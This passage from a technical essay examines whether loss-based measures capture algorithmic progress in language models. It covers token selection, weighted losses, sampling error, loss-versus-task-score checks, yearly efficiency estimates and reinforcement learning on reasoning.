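Lin and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on the same corpus. These are the percentages of problems that the models solved after seeing a few worked examples:

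| Model and test | Ordinary training | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters, GSM8K (school word problems) | 6.4 | 29.8 |
| 1.1 billion parameters, MATH (competition problems) | 2.4 | 14.0 |
| 1.1 billion parameters, average of nine tests | 21.6 | 38.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, GSM8K | 42.9 | 66.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, average of nine tests | 55.8 | 66.2 |

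The method reportedly reached the accuracy of ordinary training 5 to 10 times faster. In a broader test on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, it raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points. A fair compute multiplier would also have to include the compute used to train the reference model and run it over the corpus.

Much of the gain on mathematics probably comes from the curated data, which the baseline never saw and the selected-token model benefited from indirectly through the reference model. Lin and colleagues also tried a reference model trained only on the ordinary mathematical web pages. On six of the tests, the best version of this raised the average from 21.5 to 24.8, while the curated reference raised it to 44.1. Skipping noise thus accounts for only about a seventh of the improvement, and most of the rest is better described as data progress than as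 algorithmic progress.

The results also show that average loss can be a poor guide to task performance. Loss on the unselected tokens rose significantly even as accuracy on mathematics improved. Across five checkpoints, higher accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was associated with lower loss on the selected tokens but not on the unselected ones. A researcher who used only the average loss might therefore have rated Rho-1 as a small improvement or even a setback.

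Token selection is still an active research topic. *ssToken* (2025), a paper on a method for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower dataset), acknowledges that reference-model methods bring substantial improvements but argues for more practical and flexible ones.

### Losses that favour hard or rare tokens

Other methods train on every token but change how much each one counts. Focal loss, first developed for detecting objects in images, multiplies each token's loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that occurred and γ controls the strength of the effect. Because the weight varies by token, predicting the true probabilities doesn't minimize focal loss. With γ = 1 and the two-token example above, the model that minimizes it gives the common token a probability of about 0.77 instead of the true 0.9.

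MiLe Loss, by Su and colleagues, instead uses the entropy H of the model's prediction:

MiLe Loss = −(1 + H)^γ × ln q

The weight is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 types and γ = 1, it rises to about 11 when the model gives every type equal probability. Entropy depends only on the context and the model, so the weight is the same whichever token occurs. Predicting the true probabilities therefore still minimizes the expected loss, as long as training treats the weight as a constant. If training also optimizes the weight, a model can lower its loss by making predictions more confident than the true probabilities justify.

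Su and colleagues trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. With γ = 1, the largest model averaged 59.7% on eight tests of common sense, compared with 58.7% with the ordinary loss. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it scored 20.6% compared with 17.1% when given no examples. The gains are modest, but the common sense average also improved for the two smaller models.

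Ordinary perplexity got worse, from 5.473 to 5.492 with γ = 1 and to 5.608 with γ = 2. With γ = 2, the largest model still did better than the ordinary one on the tests of common sense. But an estimate based on average loss would count the change as a setback, because on Kaplan and colleagues' curve the higher perplexity is equivalent to losing about a quarter of the training compute. With γ = 1, the medium and rare token types in Su and colleagues' frequency buckets improved noticeably, but the common types, which make up most of the text, got slightly worse.

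Power-law decay loss is a much blunter method. Shao (2025), in *Power-Law Decay Loss for Text Generation Finetuning*, gives token type t the weight

w(t) = 1 / (freq(t) + ε)^α

where freq(t) is the type's frequency, α sets the strength and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The aim is to make a fine-tuned model write more specific and informative text. The proof gives the result directly, because the best prediction is proportional to w(t) times the true probability. In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, "the" is about 33,000 times as common as "polyphonic", so with α = 0.5 "polyphonic" has about 180 times the weight. If "the" is really 400 times as likely to come next, the best model under this loss makes it only about 2.2 times as likely. Shao warns that a large α may suppress function words and damage grammar. The paper contains no experiments, so there is no evidence yet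 that a useful value of α exists.

Fang and colleagues also turned LongPPL into a training method. Their LongCE loss multiplies the loss on each token by the ratio of its probability with the full context to its probability with a short one, capped at 5. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on books, Llama 2's accuracy on LongEval was 46% with LongCE and 24% with the ordinary loss, but its LongBench score was only 1.3 points higher with LongCE.

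### Training weights and measuring weights

A developer who fine-tunes a model to write more interesting prose may not mind distorting its probabilities, but someone measuring progress should, because the index would give better scores to models with distorted probabilities. The training weights are part of the algorithm being tested, so there is no reason for the index that measures it to use the same weights.

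Using the same weights for training and evaluation would favour the new algorithm. Rho-1 will almost certainly look good on the tokens it selected, because it trained on them. The set of selected tokens also changes during training, and two models would select different ones. MiLe Loss has a similar problem as a measure, since each model's own uncertainty sets its weights, so an overconfident model's errors would count for less. An index of this kind should use tokens or weights chosen once, with a separate model, and apply them to every model in the comparison.

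### Noise, and the limits of the reference model

Typing errors, garbled tables and random identifiers have high losses, so an index that gives more weight to difficult tokens will also give more weight to these, although a model that predicts them better hasn't become more useful. Su and colleagues warn that MiLe Loss could cause the same problem in training by giving too much weight to noisy text, which has high entropy. They left testing this to later work.

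Using a reference model to filter out noise also filters out predictable text that is too hard for the reference. Suppose the reference gives a step in a proof a probability of 5%. Under LongPPL's threshold, the index drops that step as unpredictable, even if a stronger model gives it 90%. The index can then measure how quickly weaker models catch up with the reference, but not progress beyond it. Excess loss has a similar limit, because a token that the reference predicts poorly looks like noise. The best available model is therefore the natural choice of reference, and an index for long-run trends will need a new one periodically. Each replacement changes the token weights, so researchers should score some of the same models with both references to connect the two series.

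### Sampling error on a 2% slice

Suppose a test text has 100,000 tokens, 2,000 of which (2%) are reasoning. If the loss on a single token has a standard deviation of 2, the mean loss on the reasoning tokens has a standard error of 2/√2,000, or about 0.045.

When two models read the same tokens, much of this error cancels, because a hard token is usually hard for both. Suppose that the difference between their losses on a token has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the mean difference is then 0.5/√2,000, or 0.011. To see what this means in compute, take a slice with a reducible loss of 0.6 and an exponent b of 0.1, and suppose that the new algorithm brings no improvement at all. The table shows the slice multipliers that lie within two standard errors of the true value of 1:

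| Test text | Tokens in the slice | Standard error of the difference | Range of measured multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 2,000 | 0.011 | 0.69 to 1.46 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 20,000 | 0.0035 | 0.89 to 1.13 |
| 10,000,000 tokens | 200,000 | 0.0011 | 0.96 to 1.04 |

If the two models were given different samples of text, the errors wouldn't cancel, and the range in the top row would be about 0.15 to 11.

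The ranges in the table are also too narrow, because tokens from the same document are not independent. Suppose the 2,000 tokens come from 50 proofs with 40 tokens each, and the differences within a proof have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 4.9 times as large (1 + 39 × 0.1), and the range in the top row becomes 0.45 to 2.4. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole documents instead of single tokens when they calculate error bars.

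Only repeated training runs, not more test text, can reduce the error from variation between runs. If the slice's loss varies by 0.02 between random seeds, a lucky run alone could produce a multiplier of 1.4 on this slice, and a variation of 0.05 could produce one of 2.4.

Giving small slices more weight makes the average loss noisier. In the earlier example, the test text was 90% prose, 8% code and 2% reasoning, and the alternative weights were 50%, 25% and 25%. If every token's loss is equally variable, the new weights roughly double the standard error of the average, and three quarters of the variance comes from the reasoning slice. Adding more reasoning text to the test set solves this, since the weights no longer depend on the amount of each kind of text.

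A metric computed on very few tokens can be unusable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses LongPPL on government reports alongside ordinary loss on web text. In early experiments, documents with fewer than 10 selected tokens sometimes gave extremely large values, so the evaluation skips them. This is sensible, but it is another choice about which text to measure.

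### Weights chosen after the results

If the multiplier is 1.5 on prose and 30 on reasoning, the choice of weights can put the overall multiplier anywhere between 1.5 and 30. If b is 0.1, a weight of 44% on reasoning gives 5, and a weight of 67% gives 10. Either weight can seem reasonable to someone who already knows which answer they want. Less visible choices, such as the reference model, the thresholds and the list of domains, allow the same freedom.

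Researchers can limit this by writing down the slices, the weights and the reason for them before they run the new model. Publishing the result under two or three other sets of weights also helps. If the overall multiplier moves from 1.7 to 3.5 when the weights change, as in the earlier example, the range is a more accurate result than either number.

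## Checking a loss-based estimate against task performance

Setting the weights before seeing the results keeps a researcher from picking weights that give a preferred answer, but it can't show that the weights suit the question. Task scores provide a separate check. If a new algorithm lowers loss as much as doubling the compute would, models trained with it should solve about as many problems as models trained with the old algorithm and twice the compute. If they instead match models trained with the old algorithm and four times the compute, the loss-based estimate is too low by a factor of two.

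### Measuring one change twice

The test takes a single algorithmic change and calculates its compute multiplier twice:

1. Train the old and the new algorithm on the same corpus at several levels of compute, and tune the settings of both with equal care.
2. Leave out post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model), or give every model exactly the same post-training.
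3. Find how much compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one's loss.
4. Find how much it needs to match the new one's task score, and compare the two multipliers.

These results are invented:

| Compute | Old: loss | Old: problems solved | New: loss | New: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 20% | 2.56 | 28% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 24% | 2.52 | 32% |
| 4 | 2.52 | 28% | 2.48 | 36% |
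| 8 | 2.48 | 32% | 2.45 | 40% |

With one unit of compute, the new algorithm reaches the loss that the old one reaches with two units, and the task score that the old one reaches with four. Its compute multiplier is therefore 2 when measured by loss and 4 when measured by task score. At a loss of 2.56, the old algorithm solves 24% of the problems and the new one solves 28%, so they lie on different curves on a graph of score against loss. If they lay on the same rising curve, equal loss would mean equal scores, and the two multipliers would agree.

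Task scores are noisy, however. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score of 28% has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points if the errors are independent. The old algorithm gains 4 points per doubling of compute, so 2 points corresponds to half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. The apparent factor of two between the multipliers is therefore only two standard errors from no difference. With 10,000 questions, one standard error shrinks to a factor of about 1.12. Giving both models the same questions reduces the error further, but a benchmark of ordinary size can't confirm a multiplier of 1.2.

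### Equal loss and equal scores at fixed data

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, come close to running this test. They trained over 1,500 Transformers with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters to compare placing normalisation layers before each sublayer (pre-norm) with placing them after it (post-norm). Pre-norm gave a lower loss for the same compute near the sizes they tested. When they plotted accuracy against loss on several easy benchmarks, including one of school science questions, models of both designs followed the same trend. Gundlach and colleagues' loss multiplier of 1.87 for a similar change should therefore carry over to such tasks, at least roughly.

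The same experiments show how much loss depends on tuning, and the task check can't catch an error caused by tuning two algorithms unequally. Among randomly chosen settings, only 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying 4 or 16 settings per size wasn't enough to produce a usable scaling law, while 256 gave an accurate one. A researcher who tunes the new algorithm thoroughly but copies the old one's settings from a paper will inflate the new algorithm's multiplier. The badly tuned model will also do worse on tasks, so the loss-based and task-based multipliers may agree and both be wrong.

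Extrapolation is also risky. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues gave each design its own loss floor, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at scales beyond their experiments, but pre-norm stayed ahead when the designs shared a floor.

*LLMs on the Line* gives wider evidence by comparing Transformers with the recurrent Mamba design. In the larger pair of models, Mamba's average loss over the correct answers to five benchmarks was lower by 0.16 after training on FineWeb-Edu and by 0.03 after training on C4, while the Transformer's was lower by 0.02 after training on the Pile. If about 2.0 of the Transformer's loss was reducible and the exponent b was 0.1, these gaps would equal compute factors of about 2.3, 1.2 and 1.1, respectively. The reducible loss is a guess, but the gaps are small for such a big change of architecture.

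*LLMs on the Line* also cites an exception from an earlier study, in which a model that started shallow and gained layers during training had a markedly different relation between perplexity and accuracy. Chen and colleagues' multiplier of 1.55 for a growing Transformer therefore needs to be checked against task performance, even though the data did not change.

### Correlation across many models

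Researchers have also compared loss with task scores across public models that differ in size, data and developer. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) measured how many bits per character models need to encode text, which is their loss in other units. It grouped texts and benchmarks into three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. Average benchmark scores rose linearly as bits per character fell. The correlation was between −0.9 and −1 on each coding benchmark.

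This is good evidence for measuring loss on text close to the task, as a slice multiplier does. It is weaker evidence for a multiplier based on one general text. Even a strong correlation leaves room for large errors in a single comparison. Suppose the correlation is −0.95 and one standard deviation in loss corresponds to ten times the compute. The typical scatter around the line is then equivalent to a factor of about 2 in compute. An error of that size hardly affects a ranking of models from tiny to huge, but it is as large as the multiplier of most algorithmic changes.

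In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%) of 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. Some of this came from the experimental setup. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, showed a clean trend in one group's experiments but a curve that changed direction in another's, which used a different number of answer choices.

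The relation between loss and task performance also depended on the text used to measure loss. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large corpus, had the same relation between loss and HellaSwag score. When they measured it on a collection of program code, the C4 models seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching between the two texts reversed which models looked better.

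The 39% finding is compatible with the common trend in the 2026 experiments, because a task's score can follow an unpredictable curve and still be the same for any two models with the same loss. Estimating a compute multiplier requires only that models with the same loss get the same score, which is much more likely when the training data is fixed. The shape of the curve still limits which tasks are useful. If a score rises and then falls, the old algorithm may match the new one at two different levels of compute, and a score with no trend gives no multiplier.

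### Why a score can stay flat and then jump

Part of the irregularity comes from how benchmarks turn probabilities into scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied this process on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks with five families of models. The scoring program looks up the probability of each answer, divides it by the total for the available answers, and marks the question right if the correct answer has the largest share. The score therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which don't affect the loss on the correct answer.

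Take a question with one tempting wrong answer, and three models of increasing size. The probabilities are invented:

| Model | Probability of correct answer | Loss on correct answer | Probability of wrong answer | Correct answer's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.012 | 45% | Wrong |
| Medium | 0.020 | 3.91 | 0.030 | 40% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.040 | 3.22 | 0.035 | 53% | Right |

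The loss falls by the same amount at each step. The correct answer's share drops at first because the medium model has learned that both answers are plausible, but not yet which one is true. The mark changes only at the last step.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was divided by the total for the available answers, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and right-or-wrong scoring lowered the correlations again. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, didn't restore them. The same caution applies to the agreement between Transformers and Mamba, which concerns losses on correct answers. In *LLMs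 on the Line*, that loss followed a smooth curve for Mamba on ARC-Challenge even though no Mamba model scored better than chance.

Long problems produce jumps for another reason. Suppose that a solution has 20 steps and fails if any of them is wrong:

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Chance of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |
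| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82% |

The loss on each step falls by 0.21 in total, while the score rises from almost nothing to 82%. If these steps make up 2% of a test text, the average loss falls by about 0.004, a fifth of the variation that Kaplan and colleagues saw between training runs. Token weighting therefore hides the improvement, while all-or-nothing scoring makes it look more sudden than it was.

Researchers can reduce the second problem by scoring individual steps or using problems of many lengths. Changing the scoring doesn't change the definition of a task multiplier, which relies on matching scores and doesn't require them to rise evenly. But a multiplier is nearly meaningless where scores barely change over a wide range of compute.

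### Three yearly rates

Estimates of progress over time can't use the controlled test, because they compare models that different developers trained on different data. Even so, the rates based on tasks are higher than the best-known rate based on loss:

| Estimate | What counts as equal performance | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on perplexity (2024) | Loss on news and encyclopedia articles | About 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
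| Benchmark index (2025) | Position on a scale fitted to 38 benchmarks | About 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Catch-up progress (2025) | Reaching a set score on an average of ten benchmarks | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |

The first row is Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. The second comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who had 1,324 scores for 179 models, few of which had taken the same tests. To place them on one scale, they assumed that

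score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted all these numbers at once and then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures the gain from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Dividing a year's growth in b by k and exponentiating the result gives the yearly compute multiplier. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b grew by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the multiplier is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

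As in the perplexity regression, dividing by a small, uncertain slope makes the estimate uncertain. The three generations gave values of k between 0.12 and 0.20. With b growing by 0.297 a year, that range alone puts the estimate anywhere from 4 to 12 times a year. The calculation also assumes that k stays the same at every scale and that one number can describe a model's abilities.

The third estimate, published in December 2025 by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, is more direct. It combines the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, with Epoch AI's figures for training compute. For each of a series of index scores, it measures how fast the least compute used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the scores is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average,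 with weights chosen by judgement, is about 57-fold.

The rates for individual scores range from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 30,000. The highest rate starts from Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, according to the estimates, and it is implausible that algorithms improved that much in a week. Excluding Grok 3 and one large Llama model lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16. The researcher's overall guess is a factor of about 20 a year.

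This third rate measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers become able to match an existing result with fewer resources. Progress at the frontier may be slower. The first developer to reach a score often uses more resources than necessary, and later developers know the score is possible and can learn from the first developer's model.

### How much of the gap weighting can explain

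Token weighting could account for the whole gap as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that an estimate based on loss gives a yearly multiplier of 3, that reasoning has a fixed weight in the power mean, and that b is 0.1. The table shows what the multiplier on all other text would have to be:

| Multiplier on reasoning | Other text, if reasoning has a weight of 2% | Other text, if reasoning has a weight of 10% |
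|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.96 | 2.79 |
| 16 | 2.91 | 2.53 |
| 60 | 2.85 | 2.26 |

A 60-fold yearly gain on reasoning would barely change the average. The same average is also compatible with a 3-fold yearly gain on everything, so the gap isn't evidence for either.

The experiments with fixed data suggest that weighting explains only a modest part of the gap between gains in loss and gains in reasoning. If compute efficiency improved 16-fold a year on reasoning but 3-fold on average, a new model would match the loss of a year-old model with 3 times its compute and the reasoning of one with 16 times. Loss would then understate the gain on reasoning by a factor of about five. Replacing a Transformer with Mamba shifted benchmark losses by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.3, roughly, under the assumptions above. That comparison used small models and fairly easy questions, so it doesn't rule out a larger shift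 on long mathematical problems.

The choice of method changes the estimated rate by about as much as the gap between loss-based and task-based estimates. Epoch AI lists two other calculations that Ho, Denain and colleagues made on their own index, with central results of 10 and 20 times a year, compared with 6 from the main method. All three gave the benchmarks the same weights. Task-based estimates aren't always high either. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute, on the academic questions of MMLU and finds a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The 2026 experiment with seven recipes and seven corpora found a gain of only 1.57 times a year on easy benchmarks.

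That experiment also gives a rough estimate of the effect of better data. Newer corpora added a factor of 1.51 a year when only the corpus changed, or about 1.27 on top of the newer recipes. If perplexity on old news and encyclopedia text doesn't reflect any of this gain, including it would turn a rate of 3 a year into 3.8 to 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, that is a third to three fifths of the way to 6. The figure could be quite different at the scale of commercial models.

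Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can add much more to catch-up progress. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% of the compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. The saving happens only once, but spread over two years it would multiply the yearly rate of progress by almost 6, raising a rate of 3 to 17. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify, while the catch-up estimate includes them by design.

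Estimates based on benchmarks also depend on how the tests are weighted. The Artificial Analysis index weights its ten tests equally, and several of them involve using software tools, which few developers trained for before 2024. Newer models also have more opportunity to train on the test questions or similar material. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in their fit. The weights in a task-based estimate of progress therefore need the same checks as those in a loss-based one, although the task weights are at least closer to what users want.

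### The bias that Whitfill describes

The rate of 3 may be wrong for reasons unrelated to text. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, notes that the 2024 regression treats algorithm quality as the same for every developer in a given year. But some developers have better methods than others, and developers take this into account when choosing how much data to use. The regression's estimate of the data's effect then includes some of the algorithms' effect, or the reverse.

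If developers with better algorithms also train on more data, the regression attributes too much of the improvement to data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. It overestimates the rate if better algorithms let developers manage with less data. The common version of this criticism, that models with more compute also had better algorithms, would therefore mean that progress was faster than estimated. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when data and algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

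Whitfill's one piece of evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. The exponent on training data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the regression. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so it might be about nine times too high on a logarithmic scale. A gain of 3 times a year would then fall to 1.13 times, and the compute needed to reach a given loss would take almost six years to halve.

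Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the exponents may not be comparable. The figure of 0.37 applies to one term of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which has a separate floor. The preferred regression has no floor, so its terms account for the whole loss. If the data term is a tenth of the loss, an exponent of 0.37 on that term looks like 0.037 on the total. The yearly coefficient would shrink in the same proportion, so the ratio between them would stay about the same. Correcting the rate by a factor of nine is therefore probably wrong, but the bias could still be large in either direction. If the rate is too low, correcting it would narrow the gap between loss and task performance even without weighting.

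### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Some progress doesn't show up in pretraining loss. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to work through problems at length before answering. The reward depends on the final answer, not on how well the model predicts human text. Suppose that a developer gives one copy of a pretrained model this training and leaves another copy unchanged. Both have the same pretraining loss however the tokens are weighted, so the multiplier on loss is exactly 1, no matter how many more problems the trained copy solves.

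Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH as they would have from roughly 10 times the compute. On the benchmark index, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scores 0.51 higher than GPT-4o. At the average slope of 0.168, a model without reasoning training would need about 21 times the compute to gain that much, and between 13 and 70 times at the slopes of the separate Llama generations. OpenAI hasn't published how much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, so these figures are only a guide.

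This kind of gain requires more compute to answer each question, because reasoning models write much longer answers. A multiplier based only on training compute overstates the progress, since part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use.

The index also gives a rough idea of how much recent progress pretraining loss leaves out. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60. GPT-4.5, the most capable model without reasoning training among those that Ho, Denain and colleagues list, has 2.09, and GPT-5, a reasoning model from August 2025, has 2.65. Slightly more than half of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is therefore above GPT-4.5's level. Some of that half may come from better pretraining rather than reinforcement learning, but every model in the data that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

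Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the frontier's yearly gain on the index nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69. That was several months before the first reasoning models, so something else probably contributed to the increase. Their method also detected a change in 38% of simulated cases where none had occurred.

Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for post-training. Developers publish little about how much compute it uses, and the figure of 3 times a year in Anthropic's safety policy is an informal estimate without a stated basis. Pretraining and post-training may also depend on each other. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 and became valuable only at much larger scale. If so, an improvement in pretraining could be worth more than its loss multiplier indicates once reinforcement learning follows. Testing this would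 require applying the same reinforcement learning to models from both pretraining algorithms and measuring the task multiplier again.

### When loss is enough

Loss is a sound basis for comparing two small architectural changes when both models train on the same corpus with the ordinary objective, both are well tuned, and the comparison stays near the sizes trained. For a multiplier of 1.2, loss is better than task scores, because detecting so small a difference with task scores would take a very large set of questions. Plotting score against loss is still worthwhile, since evaluating the trained models on a few tasks takes little compute compared with training them. If a new design lies off the old design's curve, it needs a multiplier measured on tasks.

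Evaluating a change to the data, training objective or post-training requires task scores from the start, as Rho-1 and reinforcement learning show. A claim about a particular ability also requires task scores, even when only the architecture has changed, unless earlier work has shown that the ability tracks the loss for that kind of change.

Gundlach and colleagues' published multipliers for separate design changes are sound measurements for small models and web text. The rate of threefold a year is a reasonable but very uncertain estimate of how quickly methods improved at predicting news and encyclopedia articles. It is a poor guide to how soon a dangerous capability can be trained with little compute, which is the concern behind the proposed international cap on training runs. If a capability takes 10^25 operations today, it would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years at threefold a year,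 and about 4 × 10^22 at 16-fold a year. A cap set at 1.1 × 10^24 would permit runs with 28 times the compute needed at the faster rate.
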